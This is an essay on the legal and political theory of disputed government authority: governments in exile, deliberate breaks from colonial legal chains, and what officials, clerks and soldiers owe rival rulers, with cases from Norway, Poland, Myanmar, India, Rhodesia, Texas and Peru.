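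This condition also limits what outsiders may do. After the English overthrew James II, Louis XIV of France recognized James's son as king of Great Britain in 1701. England considered this interference and made it one of its grounds for war. Talmon concludes that a coup by a country's own soldiers does not meet the condition, even if it is unconstitutional, and that foreign states generally intervene unlawfully if they continue to recognize the government it removed.

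States have sometimes continued to recognize elected leaders after a coup, as they did when soldiers ousted the presidents of Haiti and Sierra Leone in the 1990s. Talmon argues that this practice is too selective to make a rule, because states accepted coups against elected governments in The Gambia and Niger in the same decade. He makes an exception for countries that have specifically promised by treaty to remain democratic. *National and International Legitimacy of Governments*, published by the European Society of International Law, instead finds a "clear tendency" since the Cold War to recognize only legitimate governments.

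### Ships, insurance money and gold

On 18 May 1940, before it left Norway, the Norwegian government took over the country's merchant ships and the shipowners' claims outside occupied territory to keep them from the Germans. It appointed Øivind Lorentzen to exercise the owners' rights. Broadcasts from occupied Oslo told captains at sea to sail home or to neutral ports, but nearly all of them ignored the order. Disobeying was safer for them than for a clerk in Oslo, because the Germans could not reach them and many were in Allied ports. The finance ministry's payments system would be within an occupier's reach, as the clerk was, if its servers were in the capital.

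Lorentzen then had to establish his right to the ships' business abroad. He sued a London firm for breaking an agreement to charter a Norwegian vessel. The firm argued that the debt was located in England, where a Norwegian decree could not change who owned it. In *Lorentzen v Lydden* (1942), Justice Atkinson ruled for Lorentzen. He found that the decree was not confiscatory and that public policy required him to give effect to it, because Britain and Norway were "engaged together in a desperate war for their existence".

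That is a weak basis for a general rule, since Britain needed those ships. After the war, Justice Devlin held that a wartime Dutch decree had not transferred ownership of gold in England, because English law governs sales and seizures of movable property there. A government in exile may therefore represent its state in London but have no power over private property there.

Others who held disputed property avoided deciding who governed. The Germans tried to gain control of ten Norwegian ships in Gothenburg, in neutral Sweden, which the Norwegian government had handed to Britain. Sweden's Supreme Court released the ships in March 1942 because Britain was immune from the claim, according to *Germans Fail* (1942), a cable in New Zealand's *Grey River Argus*. The Estonian ship *Vapper* was lost in July 1940, weeks after Soviet troops occupied Estonia. Its old owners and a Soviet state shipping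 line both claimed the insurance money, and the English underwriters paid it into court, according to a case summary in the legal database i-law.

### Diplomats without a government

On 23 July 1940 the acting US secretary of state, Sumner Welles, announced that the United States would not recognize the Soviet takeover of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. The policy lasted until the three countries regained independence, according to the University of Maryland's *United States Non-Recognition Policy*. The Soviet government ordered the Baltic diplomats in America to hand over their offices, archives and property. They stayed at their posts instead, and the US government continued to accredit them.

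Unlike the Norwegian captains, Latvia's diplomats had no government to obey. Their foreign service was the only institution of the Latvian state still working. For five decades they served that state and had to judge for themselves what a Latvian government would want them to do.

The three Baltic legations also needed money. The US government had blocked Baltic assets in America to keep them from the Soviet Union, and each year it released enough to run the legations, but by 1979 that money was running out. Longo, then the State Department official responsible for the Baltic states, explains in *Baltic Tale* that if Congress had paid the legations, Moscow could have called them American puppets, and their survival would have depended on the annual budget. Longo found that Latvia still had gold at the Federal Reserve Bank. The price of gold had risen from $35 an ounce, which the United States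 stopped guaranteeing in 1971, to several hundred dollars. Latvia could sell some each year, invest the proceeds and support all three legations from the interest. Longo needed a year to persuade the Latvian envoy, Anatol Dinbergs, and then had to persuade the other two envoys, whose countries were not used to working with Latvia.

The envoys were also growing old, and no government existed to appoint new ones. Longo ruled out appointment by the United States, so the State Department let each envoy nominate a successor from his own emigrant community, subject to tacit American consent. An envoy cannot normally choose his replacement, but the arrangement worked because the United States accepted it and no other state's opinion mattered in Washington. The legations had little independence, since the United States licensed their spending and could veto the envoys' successors.

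### Poland's presidents in London

Poland's government in exile relied on the constitution of 1935, which allowed the president to name his successor in wartime. When Germany and the Soviet Union invaded in September 1939, President Ignacy Mościcki crossed into Romania, which interned him. Władysław Raczkiewicz took the oath as his replacement in Paris on 30 September, and the government moved to London in June 1940.

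In July 1945, Britain and the United States withdrew recognition from the Polish government in London and recognized a new government in Warsaw instead. Twenty-four states still had relations with the London government that October, but the last of them, the Vatican, ended them in 1958. Britain also disbanded the exiles' army after the war, and from then on obedience to them was voluntary. Their money came largely from emigrants' donations to a Polish National Fund, one of the institutions listed in *Polish Government in Exile*.

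The line of presidents continued for another forty-five years. Habielski's *Polish Presidents in Exile* recounts how Raczkiewicz appointed August Zaleski, who took office in 1947 and stayed until he died in 1972. His long tenure caused disputes, and opponents set up a rival Council of Three that claimed to be the head of state. The succession rule let a president name his successor, but the exiles had no court or electorate to settle disputes over the choice. A later president, Kazimierz Sabbat, died on 19 July 1989, and Ryszard Kaczorowski, whom he had nominated, took over that day. General Jaruzelski became president in Warsaw on the same date, which Kaczorowski called "one of history's jokes", according to Gariwo's *Ryszard Kaczorowski*.

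### When a claim ends

In practice, states eventually stop recognizing a government in exile whose claim rests on the illegality of an invasion, even though the invasion does not become lawful with age. Talmon's explanation is that the illegality counts only as long as it affects the government in the capital. Once that government no longer needs the foreign soldiers and money that installed it, other states will sooner or later accept it.

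Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978 and drove out the Khmer Rouge, under whose rule more than a million people had died. Most states objected more to the invasion than to the Khmer Rouge, who kept Cambodia's seat at the United Nations and later shared it with two other groups. After Vietnamese troops left in 1989, the United States and the European Community countries stopped supporting the exiles' claim to the seat, reasoning that the conflict had become a civil war. The seat was vacant in 1990, but no state moved its recognition from the exiles to the government in Phnom Penh, and that September the rivals agreed to form a joint council. Talmon proposed changing the law so that a government guilty of genocide would forfeit its status as soon as it lost control, even if an illegal invasion removed it.

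A vote can also end an exiled government's claim if outsiders treat the vote as free. After the First World War, the Allies still recognized the exiled king of Montenegro, although Serbian troops had occupied his country and an assembly meeting under their control had deposed him. In November 1920, Montenegrins voted in elections for a Yugoslav assembly. The Allies took this as consent to joining the Yugoslav state and stopped recognizing the king.

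The Polish exiles lost recognition without any such vote. The government in Warsaw depended on Soviet power in 1945, so by Talmon's reasoning Britain and the United States seem to have withdrawn recognition too early. The exiles later ended the claim themselves, and few claims have ended so cleanly, because Kaczorowski agreed that the condition for giving it up had been met. He accepted the presidential election of late 1990 as free, and on 22 December he gave the prewar insignia of office to the winner, Lech Wałęsa. He also signed a deed declaring his mission complete, according to portal.legnica.eu's *Ryszard Kaczorowski*.

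### What the restored states resumed

Alberska, a political scientist, describes the return of the insignia as an acknowledgment that the new Polish republic continued the prewar one. The return had little legal effect. Wałęsa had won his office under the communist constitution of 1952, as later amended, and the constitution under which Kaczorowski had held office did not come back into force. Most communist-era laws remained, because few people wanted to undo the marriages, home purchases and contracts that Poles had made under them over forty-five years.

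The Baltic states only partly restored their prewar constitutional orders. On 11 March 1990, Lithuania's parliament reinstated the 1938 constitution and suspended it the same day in favor of a provisional one. Estonia adopted a new constitution in 1992. Latvia revived its 1922 constitution, fully from 1993, but the government that the Soviet Union overthrew had itself suspended that constitution after a coup in 1934. Latvia therefore returned to the constitutional order that existed before that government.

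Continuity had its largest practical effect on citizenship, because the state and its body of citizens survived the occupation much more than its laws did. Estonia and Latvia automatically recognized as citizens the people who had held citizenship in 1940 and their descendants. Hundreds of thousands of people who had moved there under Soviet rule, and their children, had to apply.

### Myanmar since 2021

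Myanmar's army overthrew the civilian government in February 2021, three months after that government won an election. In April a committee representing the elected members of parliament announced a National Unity Government. The ambassador to the United Nations, Kyaw Moe Tun, sided with the elected politicians. The military authorities say they dismissed him on 27 February 2021 for failing to follow instructions, and in September 2026 announced that they had revoked his status, according to AsiaOne's *Myanmar government revokes status and seeks action against UN envoy* (2026).

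Myanmar's military wants to replace Kyaw Moe Tun, the country's ambassador to the UN, with Aung Thurein, a former colonel. DVB's *Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun retains Myanmar’s seat at the United Nations* (2026) reports that the UN's credentials committee again deferred the question on 2 December 2026, which leaves Kyaw Moe Tun in the seat. A statement from 191 civil society organizations, published in Burma Campaign UK's *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026), called this a "principled decision" and a public rejection of the military's leader. That overstates the outcome, since the committee only postponed the question.

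The military has represented Myanmar at the International Court of Justice since the coup. The Gambia sued Myanmar in 2019 over the army's attacks on the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and Aung San Suu Kyi, who led the civilian government, presented the defense that year. After the coup, the National Unity Government tried to withdraw Myanmar's objections to the court's jurisdiction, but the judges heard the military's lawyers instead. On 19 November 2026 the court ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide. This was the first time it had found a state responsible for that crime, according to van den Berg and Deutsch (2026), in *World court finds Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya population*. The ruling is against the state, so it would also bind the National Unity Government if it took power.

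Talmon's account does not support the 191 organizations' argument that the ruling leaves the military with no right to represent the country. He held that a government in control is still a government even if it violates human rights, and his example was Myanmar under an earlier junta. Elected members of parliament formed an exile government in December 1990 after the army ignored an election, and no state had recognized it by the time he wrote. The National Unity Government would also fail his conditions, because Myanmar's own soldiers carried out the coup.

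Its claim rests on the November 2020 election, which chose a parliament for a five-year term. The military has since held its own election, which the same organizations call a sham. The United States stopped recognizing Panama's ousted president, Eric Delvalle, when his term ended in September 1989. Talmon thought that states need not do this automatically, which seems right, since otherwise a usurper would only have to wait for the term to expire. But an elected government whose term has expired cannot renew its mandate while its opponents control the polling stations, and the Polish exiles waited forty-five years for an election they could accept.

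## Autochthony: breaking the legal chain on purpose

Politicians in several former British territories deliberately broke their legal link to Britain, during the same decades in which the Polish presidents in London and the Baltic envoys in Washington were keeping an old line of legal authority unbroken. The territories had become independent lawfully, under acts of the British Parliament. If the politicians had made their constitutions by the methods those acts laid down, lawyers could have traced every law back to Westminster.

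Autochthony, from the Greek for "self" and "earth", is a constitution's claim to rest on its own country's authority rather than on a grant from a former ruler. Kenneth Wheare, who gave the standard account in 1960, distinguished it from autonomy. New Zealand already governed itself, but its parliament still owed its powers to British statutes. The newer states wanted a constitution "rooted in their own native soil", as Wheare put it (quoted in Bagchi 2015, *Exploring Constitutional Legitimacy*).

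Swaminathan (2013), in *India's benign constitutional revolution*, gives two reasons why India's framers broke the legal chain on purpose. The first was sentiment, since people who had fought British rule did not want their state founded on a British grant. The second was that the British Parliament might repeal the independence act it had passed. Nobody expected it to, but the framers did not want their independence to depend on British restraint.

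Under Kelsen's theory, a country gets a new basic norm only through an act that the old legal order did not permit. The Americans had fought a war, but countries that had received independence by statute had to arrange a breach. Finnis wrote that their framers took care to do something illegal "so as to make up a revolution, however contrived". Most scholars of the time thought that opening the text with "We, the People" would not have been enough, because those words do not change who authorized the drafters.

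### India's two deliberate errors

The British had set up India's Constituent Assembly in 1946, and the Indian Independence Act of 1947 confirmed its power to write a constitution. Swaminathan reads the Act as requiring the Governor-General to assent to the finished text in the name of the Crown. The Assembly adopted the constitution in November 1949 without asking for his assent. In Article 395 it also repealed the Independence Act, the law that gave it its powers, although it had no authority to do so.

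Pakistan's assembly worked under the same British act as India's and also passed constitutional laws without the Governor-General's assent. Pakistan's highest court struck those laws down in 1955 because they lacked that assent. But Pakistan's Governor-General had dissolved the assembly, and his lawyers used the missing assent to defend him, whereas in India the Governor-General, the judges and the British government all went along with the new constitution.

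Many Indian lawyers see no break in the legal chain. According to Firstpost's *How India Became Democratic*, the view that has mostly prevailed is that self-government grew in stages from a British act of 1919 and that independence completed the process. People can evidently agree that a constitution binds them while disagreeing about where its authority came from.

### Ireland's two pedigrees

Two bodies enacted the Irish Free State's first constitution. In October 1922 the Dáil, the lower house of the Irish parliament, passed it while sitting as a constituent assembly, and declared that lawful authority came from God to the people. That December the British Parliament passed its own act giving the same text the force of law. In a 1934 dissent, the Irish chief justice, Hugh Kennedy, relied on the Dáil's authority. The Privy Council in London relied on the British act the following year,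 and Swaminathan also traces the 1922 constitution to Westminster.

Éamon de Valera had opposed the 1922 settlement during the Irish civil war. By 1937 he was head of government and wanted a constitution whose authority came only from the Irish people. The Dáil approved a new draft but left its enactment to a referendum instead of using the existing amendment procedure. Voters enacted it by 685,105 to 526,945.

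Bagchi regards a referendum majority as one of the strongest possible expressions of social consensus, but 43 percent of these Irish voters had voted no. The new constitution also required sitting judges to declare that they would uphold it or lose their posts. General Zia made a similar demand of Pakistan's judges in 1981, but in Ireland voters had just approved the text the judges had to uphold.

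### Ceylon's members of parliament meet elsewhere

Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, became independent in 1948 under a constitution of British origin, with the British monarch as head of state. *The 1972 Republican Constitution in the Postcolonial Constitutional Evolution of Sri Lanka* (2023) describes a lasting resentment that this constitution had not come out of a nationalist struggle, as India's had. Before the election of May 1970, the United Front, a coalition of nationalists and Marxists, asked voters to let the members they elected to parliament also sit as a constituent assembly. The coalition won 115 of the 151 elected seats. In July the members met in a school auditorium instead of the parliament chamber, and on 22 May 1972 they enacted a republican constitution.

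The coalition held more than two-thirds of the seats, so it could have amended the old constitution lawfully. Its lawyers argued that parts of section 29, which barred laws that discriminated against religious or ethnic communities, could not be amended, and the Privy Council had suggested as much in 1964. Welikala (2023), in *The Failure of Jennings' Constitutional Experiment in Ceylon*, argues that section 29 only set a procedure for changing the constitution and that all of it could be amended. If so, Ceylon could have become a republic without a legal revolution. Welikala thinks the coalition chose a revolution for ideological reasons and then fitted its legal argument to that choice.

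The break disadvantaged minorities, because the new constitution dropped section 29, gave Buddhism its own chapter and made Sinhala the official language. Every party in parliament had helped form the assembly, the Colombo Telegraph notes, but the main Tamil party walked out in 1971 after the majority rejected its proposals on language.

The members also gave themselves two extra years in office. J. R. Jayewardene, the leader of the opposition, had pointed out at the start that fewer than half the voters had supported the coalition. His party won the next election and replaced the constitution in September 1978. De Silva remarks in *A Tale of Three Constitutions* that the 1972 constitution barely survived the defeat of the government that introduced it.

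### Canada keeps the chain

Until 1982 only the British Parliament could change the central parts of Canada's constitution, because Canadian politicians had never agreed on an amendment procedure. At their request, Parliament passed a final act that gave Canada a charter of rights and its own amendment procedure. Section 2 provided that no later British act would be part of Canadian law. Canadians call this patriation, and the legal commentary *The Canada Act 1982* dates the end of British authority to 17 April of that year.

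Canada's 1982 constitutional settlement was lawful but lacked general consent. The government of Quebec rejected it and many Indigenous peoples opposed it, as Queen's Law's *Dean Mark Walters on the Charter at 40* recounts. The settlement applied to them anyway. A payments system that accepted only lawful amendments would have recognized Canada's new constitution in 1982 and rejected India's in 1950, but that check would not have shown whether the people concerned agreed to either one.

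### Can a parliament give up power for good?

On the traditional view, the British Parliament can make or repeal any law but can't bind its successors, so it seems a later Parliament could repeal section 2 and legislate for Canada again.

Oliver (1994), in *The 1982 Patriation of the Canadian Constitution*, distinguishes two readings of such a power. Parliament keeps a "continuing" power whatever it enacts, and any new procedure it creates for Canada stays subordinate to that power. If the power is "self-embracing", Parliament can use it to end it, so that the new procedure takes its validity from the old one and then replaces it. Oliver finds both readings coherent. The Supreme Court of Canada had held in 1981 that Westminster's power was undiminished, but did not say which kind it was.

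The same event can therefore have different legal effects in two legal systems. Suppose the British Parliament passed a tax on Canadians. An English judge who held the traditional view would have to call the tax valid, because in her legal system Parliament never lost the power to impose it. A Canadian judge could answer that the power ended in 1982. Neither would be wrong about her own country's law, and no court has authority over both.

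English judges have mostly avoided the question. In *Blackburn v Attorney-General* (1971), Raymond Blackburn, a former member of parliament, tried to stop the government from joining the European Common Market, arguing that this would give away part of Parliament's sovereignty forever. Lord Denning observed that in theory Parliament could take back the independence it had granted to the dominions, but that nobody could imagine it doing so. "Legal theory must give way to practical politics," he said. He did not expect Parliament to withdraw from the Common Market either, though he left that question until it arose, and Britain did leave the European Union in 2020.

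Denning's two predictions fared differently because different countries' courts decide the two questions, a factor the theory leaves out. British courts decided whether European law applied in Britain, and they followed Parliament when it reversed its decision. Canadian courts, which decide what law applies in Canada, would not follow a Westminster statute that claimed to apply there. Geddis (2006), in a review of Oliver's book *The Constitution of Independence*, makes the same point about New Zealand, where he doubts that anyone expects the courts to give such a statute any weight. The remaining dispute is theoretical and concerns whether New Zealand became independent through an unbroken legal chain or through a "disguised revolution".

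Lawyers can't settle that dispute from the statutes alone. In 1986 New Zealand's parliament ended Westminster's remaining power to legislate for the country. Bagchi reads this as the moment when parliament became sovereign on its own authority, yet Geoffrey Palmer, the minister responsible for much of the reform, said that the act "contains nothing radical". Morris, in *Book Review*, quotes Palmer and suggests that Oliver, who ultimately preferred the self-embracing reading, could easily have chosen the other one if not for what officials and politicians believed. That favors Hart's view that official practice determines the ultimate rule.

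It also makes a deliberate break look less important than those who made one thought. The constitutional theorist Geoffrey Marshall objected that a break cuts the old legal root without giving the new system one. He also considered whether a country could change its constitution locally and whether its people, judges and officials accepted it as authoritative. Australia does well on both counts without a break. Its voters approved the constitution before the British Parliament enacted it in 1900, and they can amend it by referendum.

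### Nine states instead of thirteen

The American founders also broke the legal chain, but they did it by violating their own rules. Under the Articles of Confederation, any change to the Articles needed the agreement of Congress and then of all thirteen state legislatures. In February 1787 Congress called a convention to revise the Articles, but the delegates wrote a new constitution instead. Under its Article VII, the constitution would take effect among the ratifying states once nine had approved it through special conventions rather than their legislatures.

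On 21 June 1788, New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify the US Constitution. Under Article VII of the Constitution, that was enough to establish it among the nine states. Under the Articles of Confederation, the ratification changed nothing, because Congress and all thirteen state legislatures had to approve any amendment and had not done so. Each rule belonged to one of the two competing legal orders, so anyone deciding which rule governed had to choose between the orders first.

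James Madison admitted the departure in *The Federalist*, a set of essays defending the new text. He thought it absurd to let one state decide the fate of twelve, and Rhode Island had sent no delegates to the convention. He added that the convention had only proposed the text, which would be worthless unless the people approved it.

The choice of conventions over legislatures rests on a theory that the French writer Emmanuel Sieyès set out in 1789. A legislature has only the powers that a constitution gives it. Making the constitution takes a different power, which Sieyès called constituent power. He held that this power belongs to the nation and that no existing constitution limits it. The theory explains how a founding can be illegal and still have authority. But it does not settle who may speak for the nation, so any officer who seizes power can claim to do so.

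The founders partly met this difficulty by applying the Constitution only to the states that ratified it, which left out North Carolina and Rhode Island when George Washington took office in April 1789. Both ratified later, so by May 1790 every state had consented, though not in the way the Articles required. Rhode Island's convention approved the Constitution by 34 votes to 32, days after the US Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with the state. Even so, Rhode Island could choose whether to join, a choice Quebec did not have in 1982, although Canada's legal chain was intact.

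### Telling a founding from a usurpation

India's Constituent Assembly in 1949 and Ian Smith's government in 1965 both held their powers under British law, and both adopted a constitution that British law did not permit. Kelsen's definition of revolution covers both acts, as well as General Zia's seizure of power. If all three have the same legal form, a founding may differ from a usurpation only in that people have come to admire it.

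In Uganda in 1966 and Ceylon in 1972, sitting members of parliament replaced the constitution outside its own rules, but they went about it very differently. Ugandan members passed the text on the day they received it, with soldiers around them. Ceylon's coalition had put its plan in an election manifesto, and the assembly then worked on the text for almost two years. Plotters avoid giving advance notice because it gives opponents time to organize, but notice does not protect a minority that is bound to lose the vote, as Ceylon's Tamils found.

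Participation is a test that distinguishes Rhodesia from Ireland, since nearly all of Smith's voters belonged to the white minority. It is less useful for the admired foundings of India and the United States. Provincial legislators chose India's Constituent Assembly, voting in religious blocs, and Congress won 202 of the 210 "general" seats, according to Seminar's *Constitutional predilections*. Most Americans could not vote for delegates to the ratifying conventions. Bagchi concedes that the framers in both countries took a "somewhat patronising view" of everyone else, but argues that the people they excluded later accepted the constitutions by voting under them once they could.

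Voting under a constitution is weak evidence that people accept it if they have no alternative. Egyptians approved a new constitution by referendum in January 2014, six months after the army removed President Mohamed Morsi, and then elected the coup's leader president. Bagchi doubts that the apparent consensus was genuine, because the new rulers had killed hundreds of protesters and were prosecuting Morsi's supporters.

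Better evidence of acceptance comes when opponents of a constitution can campaign against it, win office under it and change it. De Valera's opponents took power in 1948 and kept Ireland's 1937 constitution. Sri Lanka's opposition won in 1977 and replaced the 1972 constitution, which had been open to challenge but did not gain lasting acceptance. Rhodesia's majority got a free vote only in 1980, after a war, and Smith's constitution did not last.

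That evidence takes years to arrive, but on the day of the break an official can find out whether the founders announced their plan, who was allowed to vote for them, and whether the old authority still demands obedience. Britain and the other Commonwealth governments had agreed in April 1949 that India could stay in the Commonwealth as a republic, so nobody in London was sending Indian officials contrary orders when the constitution took effect the following January. Rhodesia's officials, however, had conflicting instructions from Smith and from the governor who had dismissed him.

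## What officials and soldiers should do while authority is disputed

After Smith declared Rhodesia independent, both he and the British governor wanted officials to stay in their jobs, but the governor had forbidden them to help the rebellion. A registrar of births could obey both men, but a police officer ordered to detain one of Smith's opponents had to choose between them. An official's duty therefore depends partly on the task, and officials may have to act long before it is clear who rules.

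### When a subject may change sides

Thomas Hobbes wrote for people living under disputed authority. Parliament executed King Charles I in January 1649, and the new republic demanded obedience from his former subjects. In *A Review, and Conclusion*, the last chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes (1651) tried to specify when a subject becomes obliged to obey a conqueror.

An ordinary subject is free to submit to the enemy once he lives behind enemy lines, because his old ruler no longer protects him. He is bound to the conqueror only if he consents, either in words or by living openly under the conqueror's protection. A prisoner in chains has promised nothing, so he may still escape.

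Hobbes holds that a soldier has a further obligation. He may not change sides while his old ruler is still fighting and still provides for him. Hobbes did not discuss clerks here, but a clerk who has taken a government's pay seems closer to the soldier than to an ordinary subject. She can also check both conditions, since she knows whether her wages arrive and whether the old government is still fighting. The test does not apply in the same way to the finance ministry's payments system, which needs no wages. Whether the system pays the soldiers also helps determine whether they are free to change sides.

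Hobbes denied that submission helps the enemy, because the enemy takes only part of a man's property if he submits and all of it if he refuses. That is true of land and money but less true of skill, because a conqueror can seize an accountant's house but needs his cooperation to use his skill in running the treasury.

### Hume's five titles and Kant's two duties

Hume argued in *Of the objects of allegiance* (1740), a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, that the need for peace gives people a reason to obey some government but does not determine which one. If each person obeyed whichever ruler they thought best for the public, they would disagree and end up with no government. People therefore rely on general rules, as they do for property. Hume listed five grounds of allegiance: long possession of power, present possession, conquest, succession and positive law.

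Long possession is the most common ground for a government's authority. Hume wrote that a man soon acquires a right to a horse, but that a century is hardly enough to remove every doubt about a new government. Present possession counts when nobody has held power for long. Positive law has limited force. Hume thought that if an old legislature suddenly replaced the whole system of government, few subjects would feel bound by the change unless it clearly served the public good.

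A ruler who has all five grounds has the strongest possible title, but in a coup these grounds support different people. The ousted president has positive law on his side, and the general has present possession. Hume claimed only that possession and conquest have some force and can decide between otherwise equal titles. He did not rank the grounds, and he expected soldiers to settle most such disputes. He also noticed that later rulers can make an earlier ruler's title look lawful. William III took the English throne in 1689 with a disputed title, which gained this appearance because the next three monarchs held the throne on the same title, but his officials had to decide without knowing that this would happen.

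Kant held in *Kant's Philosophy of Law*, a translation of his 1797 work, that subjects may never resist the supreme power, even when its abuses seem unbearable. A law that permitted resistance would make the people supreme and the judges of their own case. Their representatives in parliament may refuse the executive's demands but may not force it to act. Yet once a revolution has succeeded and founded a new constitution, subjects must obey the new order even though it began unlawfully.

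Kant's position is consistent, because the duty to obey the old government before a revolution succeeds and the duty to obey the new one afterwards both protect the existence of a legal order. But he gives no test for when a revolution has succeeded, so a clerk can't tell from his account when the duty changes. Kant also held that a deposed monarch who tries to regain power keeps his right to it, because the rebellion was unjust, so the clerk may owe obedience to one ruler while another still has the right to rule.

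### The people who would not swear

In January 1650 the English republic required every adult man to promise loyalty to a commonwealth "without a King or House of Lords". Anyone who refused lost the right to sue in court. Many Presbyterian ministers refused because they had sworn in 1643 to defend the king's person and authority. One of them, Edward Gee, argued that subjects owed usurpers none of the obedience they owed to lawful magistrates.

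The same conflict arose again after James II fled in 1688 and Parliament gave the crown to William and Mary. William Sancroft, the archbishop of Canterbury, lost his post for refusing the new oath, as did several other bishops and about four hundred clergy. Contemporaries called them non-jurors. Sancroft and four of the other bishops refused even though James had put them on trial in 1688 for petitioning against one of his orders. The non-jurors had sworn allegiance to James, and he was still alive and had not released them from their oath.

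The non-jurors' position exposes a weakness in Hobbes's. A ruler needs his servants' oaths most when he is losing, so an oath that lapses when he can no longer protect them is of little use to him. The non-jurors mostly lived quietly under William and obeyed ordinary laws, but refused to declare that he had a right to their allegiance. An official can often make the same distinction by continuing to issue licenses while declining to sign a statement that the coup was lawful.

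New rulers have reason to accept that arrangement. Hobbes thought that conquerors endanger their states by demanding approval of their past actions, because "scarce a Common-wealth in the world" began in a way that conscience could justify.

### Protecting the servant and the public

Officials and soldiers who obey the current ruler risk being tried for treason if the other side wins. Henry VII took the crown at the Battle of Bosworth in August 1485. He dated his reign from the day before, so that Parliament could condemn as traitors the men who had fought for Richard III, who was then king. Ten years later, while facing challengers to his own throne, Henry approved the opposite rule. *The Act 11 Hen. 7 1495*, also called the Treason Act 1495, protects anyone who serves the king "for the tyme being" in his wars from later punishment for that service. It excludes those who desert their allegiance,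 and declares any later contrary law void.

The Act spares a soldier from investigating his king's title and gives him a reason not to desert. Cannon, in *De facto Act*, doubts that it comforted anyone, since a later parliament could repeal it. Its protection also depended on who the winner's judges thought had been king, so it did not save Sir Henry Vane, a leading figure in the republic, who relied on it at his treason trial in 1662. The judges held that Charles II had been king in fact as well as by right since his father's execution, even though rebels had kept him from governing, and Vane was beheaded.

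The de facto officer doctrine protects members of the public who rely on an official whose appointment was invalid. Suppose a registrar's appointment is void because the minister who signed it had already been dismissed. If she holds the post openly and people reasonably take her for the registrar, courts treat the marriages she records as valid. She usually cannot use the doctrine to claim the post. The US Supreme Court held in 1886 that the office itself must also be lawful, so the doctrine does not cover a member of a revolutionary tribunal that a general has just set up.

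Courts abroad disagreed about how far to extend this protection to Rhodesia. In 1970 an English judge refused to recognize a Rhodesian divorce because the judge who granted it had taken office under Smith's constitution, so the couple were still married in England. Another Commonwealth court accepted the work of an official who administered dead people's estates, although the minister who appointed him had lost office. The second approach seems better, since refusing to recognize a divorce or an inheritance hurts a family and barely affects the usurper.

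### Bonds for medicine

The American Civil War produced a general test for a usurper's acts. The United States had given Texas $5 million in bonds in 1851, and some were still in the state treasury, reserved for schools, when Texas voted to leave the Union in 1861. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Texas v. White* (1869), a convention with no legal authority ordered state officers to swear loyalty to the Confederacy and said it would fill the post of anyone who refused as though that officer had died. The governor and the secretary of state refused and lost their offices.

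Texas law required the governor to sign each bond before anyone could cash it. The secessionist legislature repealed that rule, and in January 1865 a state military board agreed to sell bonds to two men named White and Chiles in return for medicines and cotton cards (tools for preparing cotton for spinning). After the war, Texas sued to recover the bonds.

The Court held that acts "necessary to peace and good order among citizens", such as marriages, inheritances and transfers of property, were generally valid even under an unlawful government. Acts that supported the rebellion or defeated citizens' just rights were generally void. The Court voided the sale because the board existed to wage war against the United States, even though the buyers argued that medicines and cotton cards were harmless.

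Two details would help an official who has to pay out money during a dispute. In 1862 George Paschal, a Texan loyal to the Union, warned the US Treasury that the state's new rulers might try to sell the bonds, which it could recognize by the missing signature. The Treasury then generally refused to pay unsigned bonds, so a formality from before secession became a way to detect unauthorized sales. The second detail is that Texas had had three governors since the war, with different claims to the office, but all three had approved the lawsuit. The Court therefore did not need to decide which had held office lawfully.

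Lord Pearce proposed a similar test in his dissent from the Privy Council's decision in *Madzimbamuto v Lardner-Burke* (1968). He adopted the conditions Fieldsend had set in the Rhodesian court, that an act must serve the ordinary running of the state and must not help the usurpers, and added that it must not contradict the lawful sovereign's policy. According to a summary in *Why the Zimbabwe Supreme Court could not endorse Chamisa*, he feared chaos if courts disregarded everything the regime did for the territory's lawful needs. His fear had some basis, since within weeks of the Privy Council's ruling Rhodesia's High Court had suspended all criminal proceedings until it decided how the ruling affected a pending trial, the *Press* reported in *Rhodesian Judges In A Dilemma* (1968).

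### A marriage, a payroll and a shipment of rifles

Suppose a general has seized the capital while the elected president holds out in another city. Officials in the capital are asked to register a couple's marriage, pay the monthly salaries, and approve a rifle purchase for the general's defense minister.

The marriage passes both tests, because the couple would have had the same right under the president and registering it does not help the general. If he has added a loyalty pledge to the form, the registrar should leave the pledge out if she can.

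Nurses and teachers should be paid, because the public needs their work whoever governs. Whether to pay soldiers is harder to decide. The old law fixed their wages and many of them had no part in the coup, but paying the troops around the presidential palace directly helps the usurper, which Lord Pearce's test does not allow. A bonus that the general has promised his troops clearly fails the same test. A clerk could reasonably pay all soldiers what they had earned before the coup and withhold later wages from the units enforcing it, but she may not know which units those are, and unpaid soldiers may start looting.

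The rifle purchase also fails. The Texas case suggests that an order for bandages from the same ministry might fail too if they are meant for the general's campaign, although an order for a public hospital would pass. The clerk therefore has to consider who is buying as well as what they are buying.

Both tests work only if someone already knows which side is the rebellion. The judges in Washington knew because the war was over. If each man calls the other a usurper and the clerk can't tell who is right, she can apply the test to both sides, doing what either government would need done and delaying anything that would help one defeat the other. This is unfair to the lawful government, which is entitled to buy rifles to defend itself. But she can release a delayed payment later, and she may never recover money paid to an arms dealer.

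### Instructions written in advance

Under Article 46 of Peru's constitution, nobody owes obedience to a usurping government or to anyone who takes public office in violation of the constitution, and the acts of usurpers are void.

On 7 December 2022, President Pedro Castillo of Peru announced on television that he was dissolving Congress and would rule by decree. Congress was due to vote that day on removing him. The constitution let him dissolve Congress only if it had denied confidence to two cabinets, which it had not done. Ministers resigned, and the armed forces and police announced that they would not support a breach of the constitution. The president of the Constitutional Court said publicly that nobody owed obedience to a usurper. Congress removed Castillo by 101 votes to 6, and police arrested him on his way to the Mexican embassy. His vice president took office the same afternoon.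 In November 2025 a court sentenced him to more than eleven years in prison for conspiracy to commit rebellion.

The clause worked because almost everyone could see the violation. A similar clause in the previous constitution had failed in 1992, when President Alberto Fujimori closed Congress with the army's support. In 2019, officers could not tell from Article 46 alone which of two rival presidents was the usurper. President Martín Vizcarra had dissolved Congress, arguing that it had in effect denied his government its confidence a second time. Congress then voted to suspend him and swore in his vice president instead. The military backed Vizcarra, the vice president resigned the next day, and the Constitutional Court later upheld the dissolution by four votes to three.

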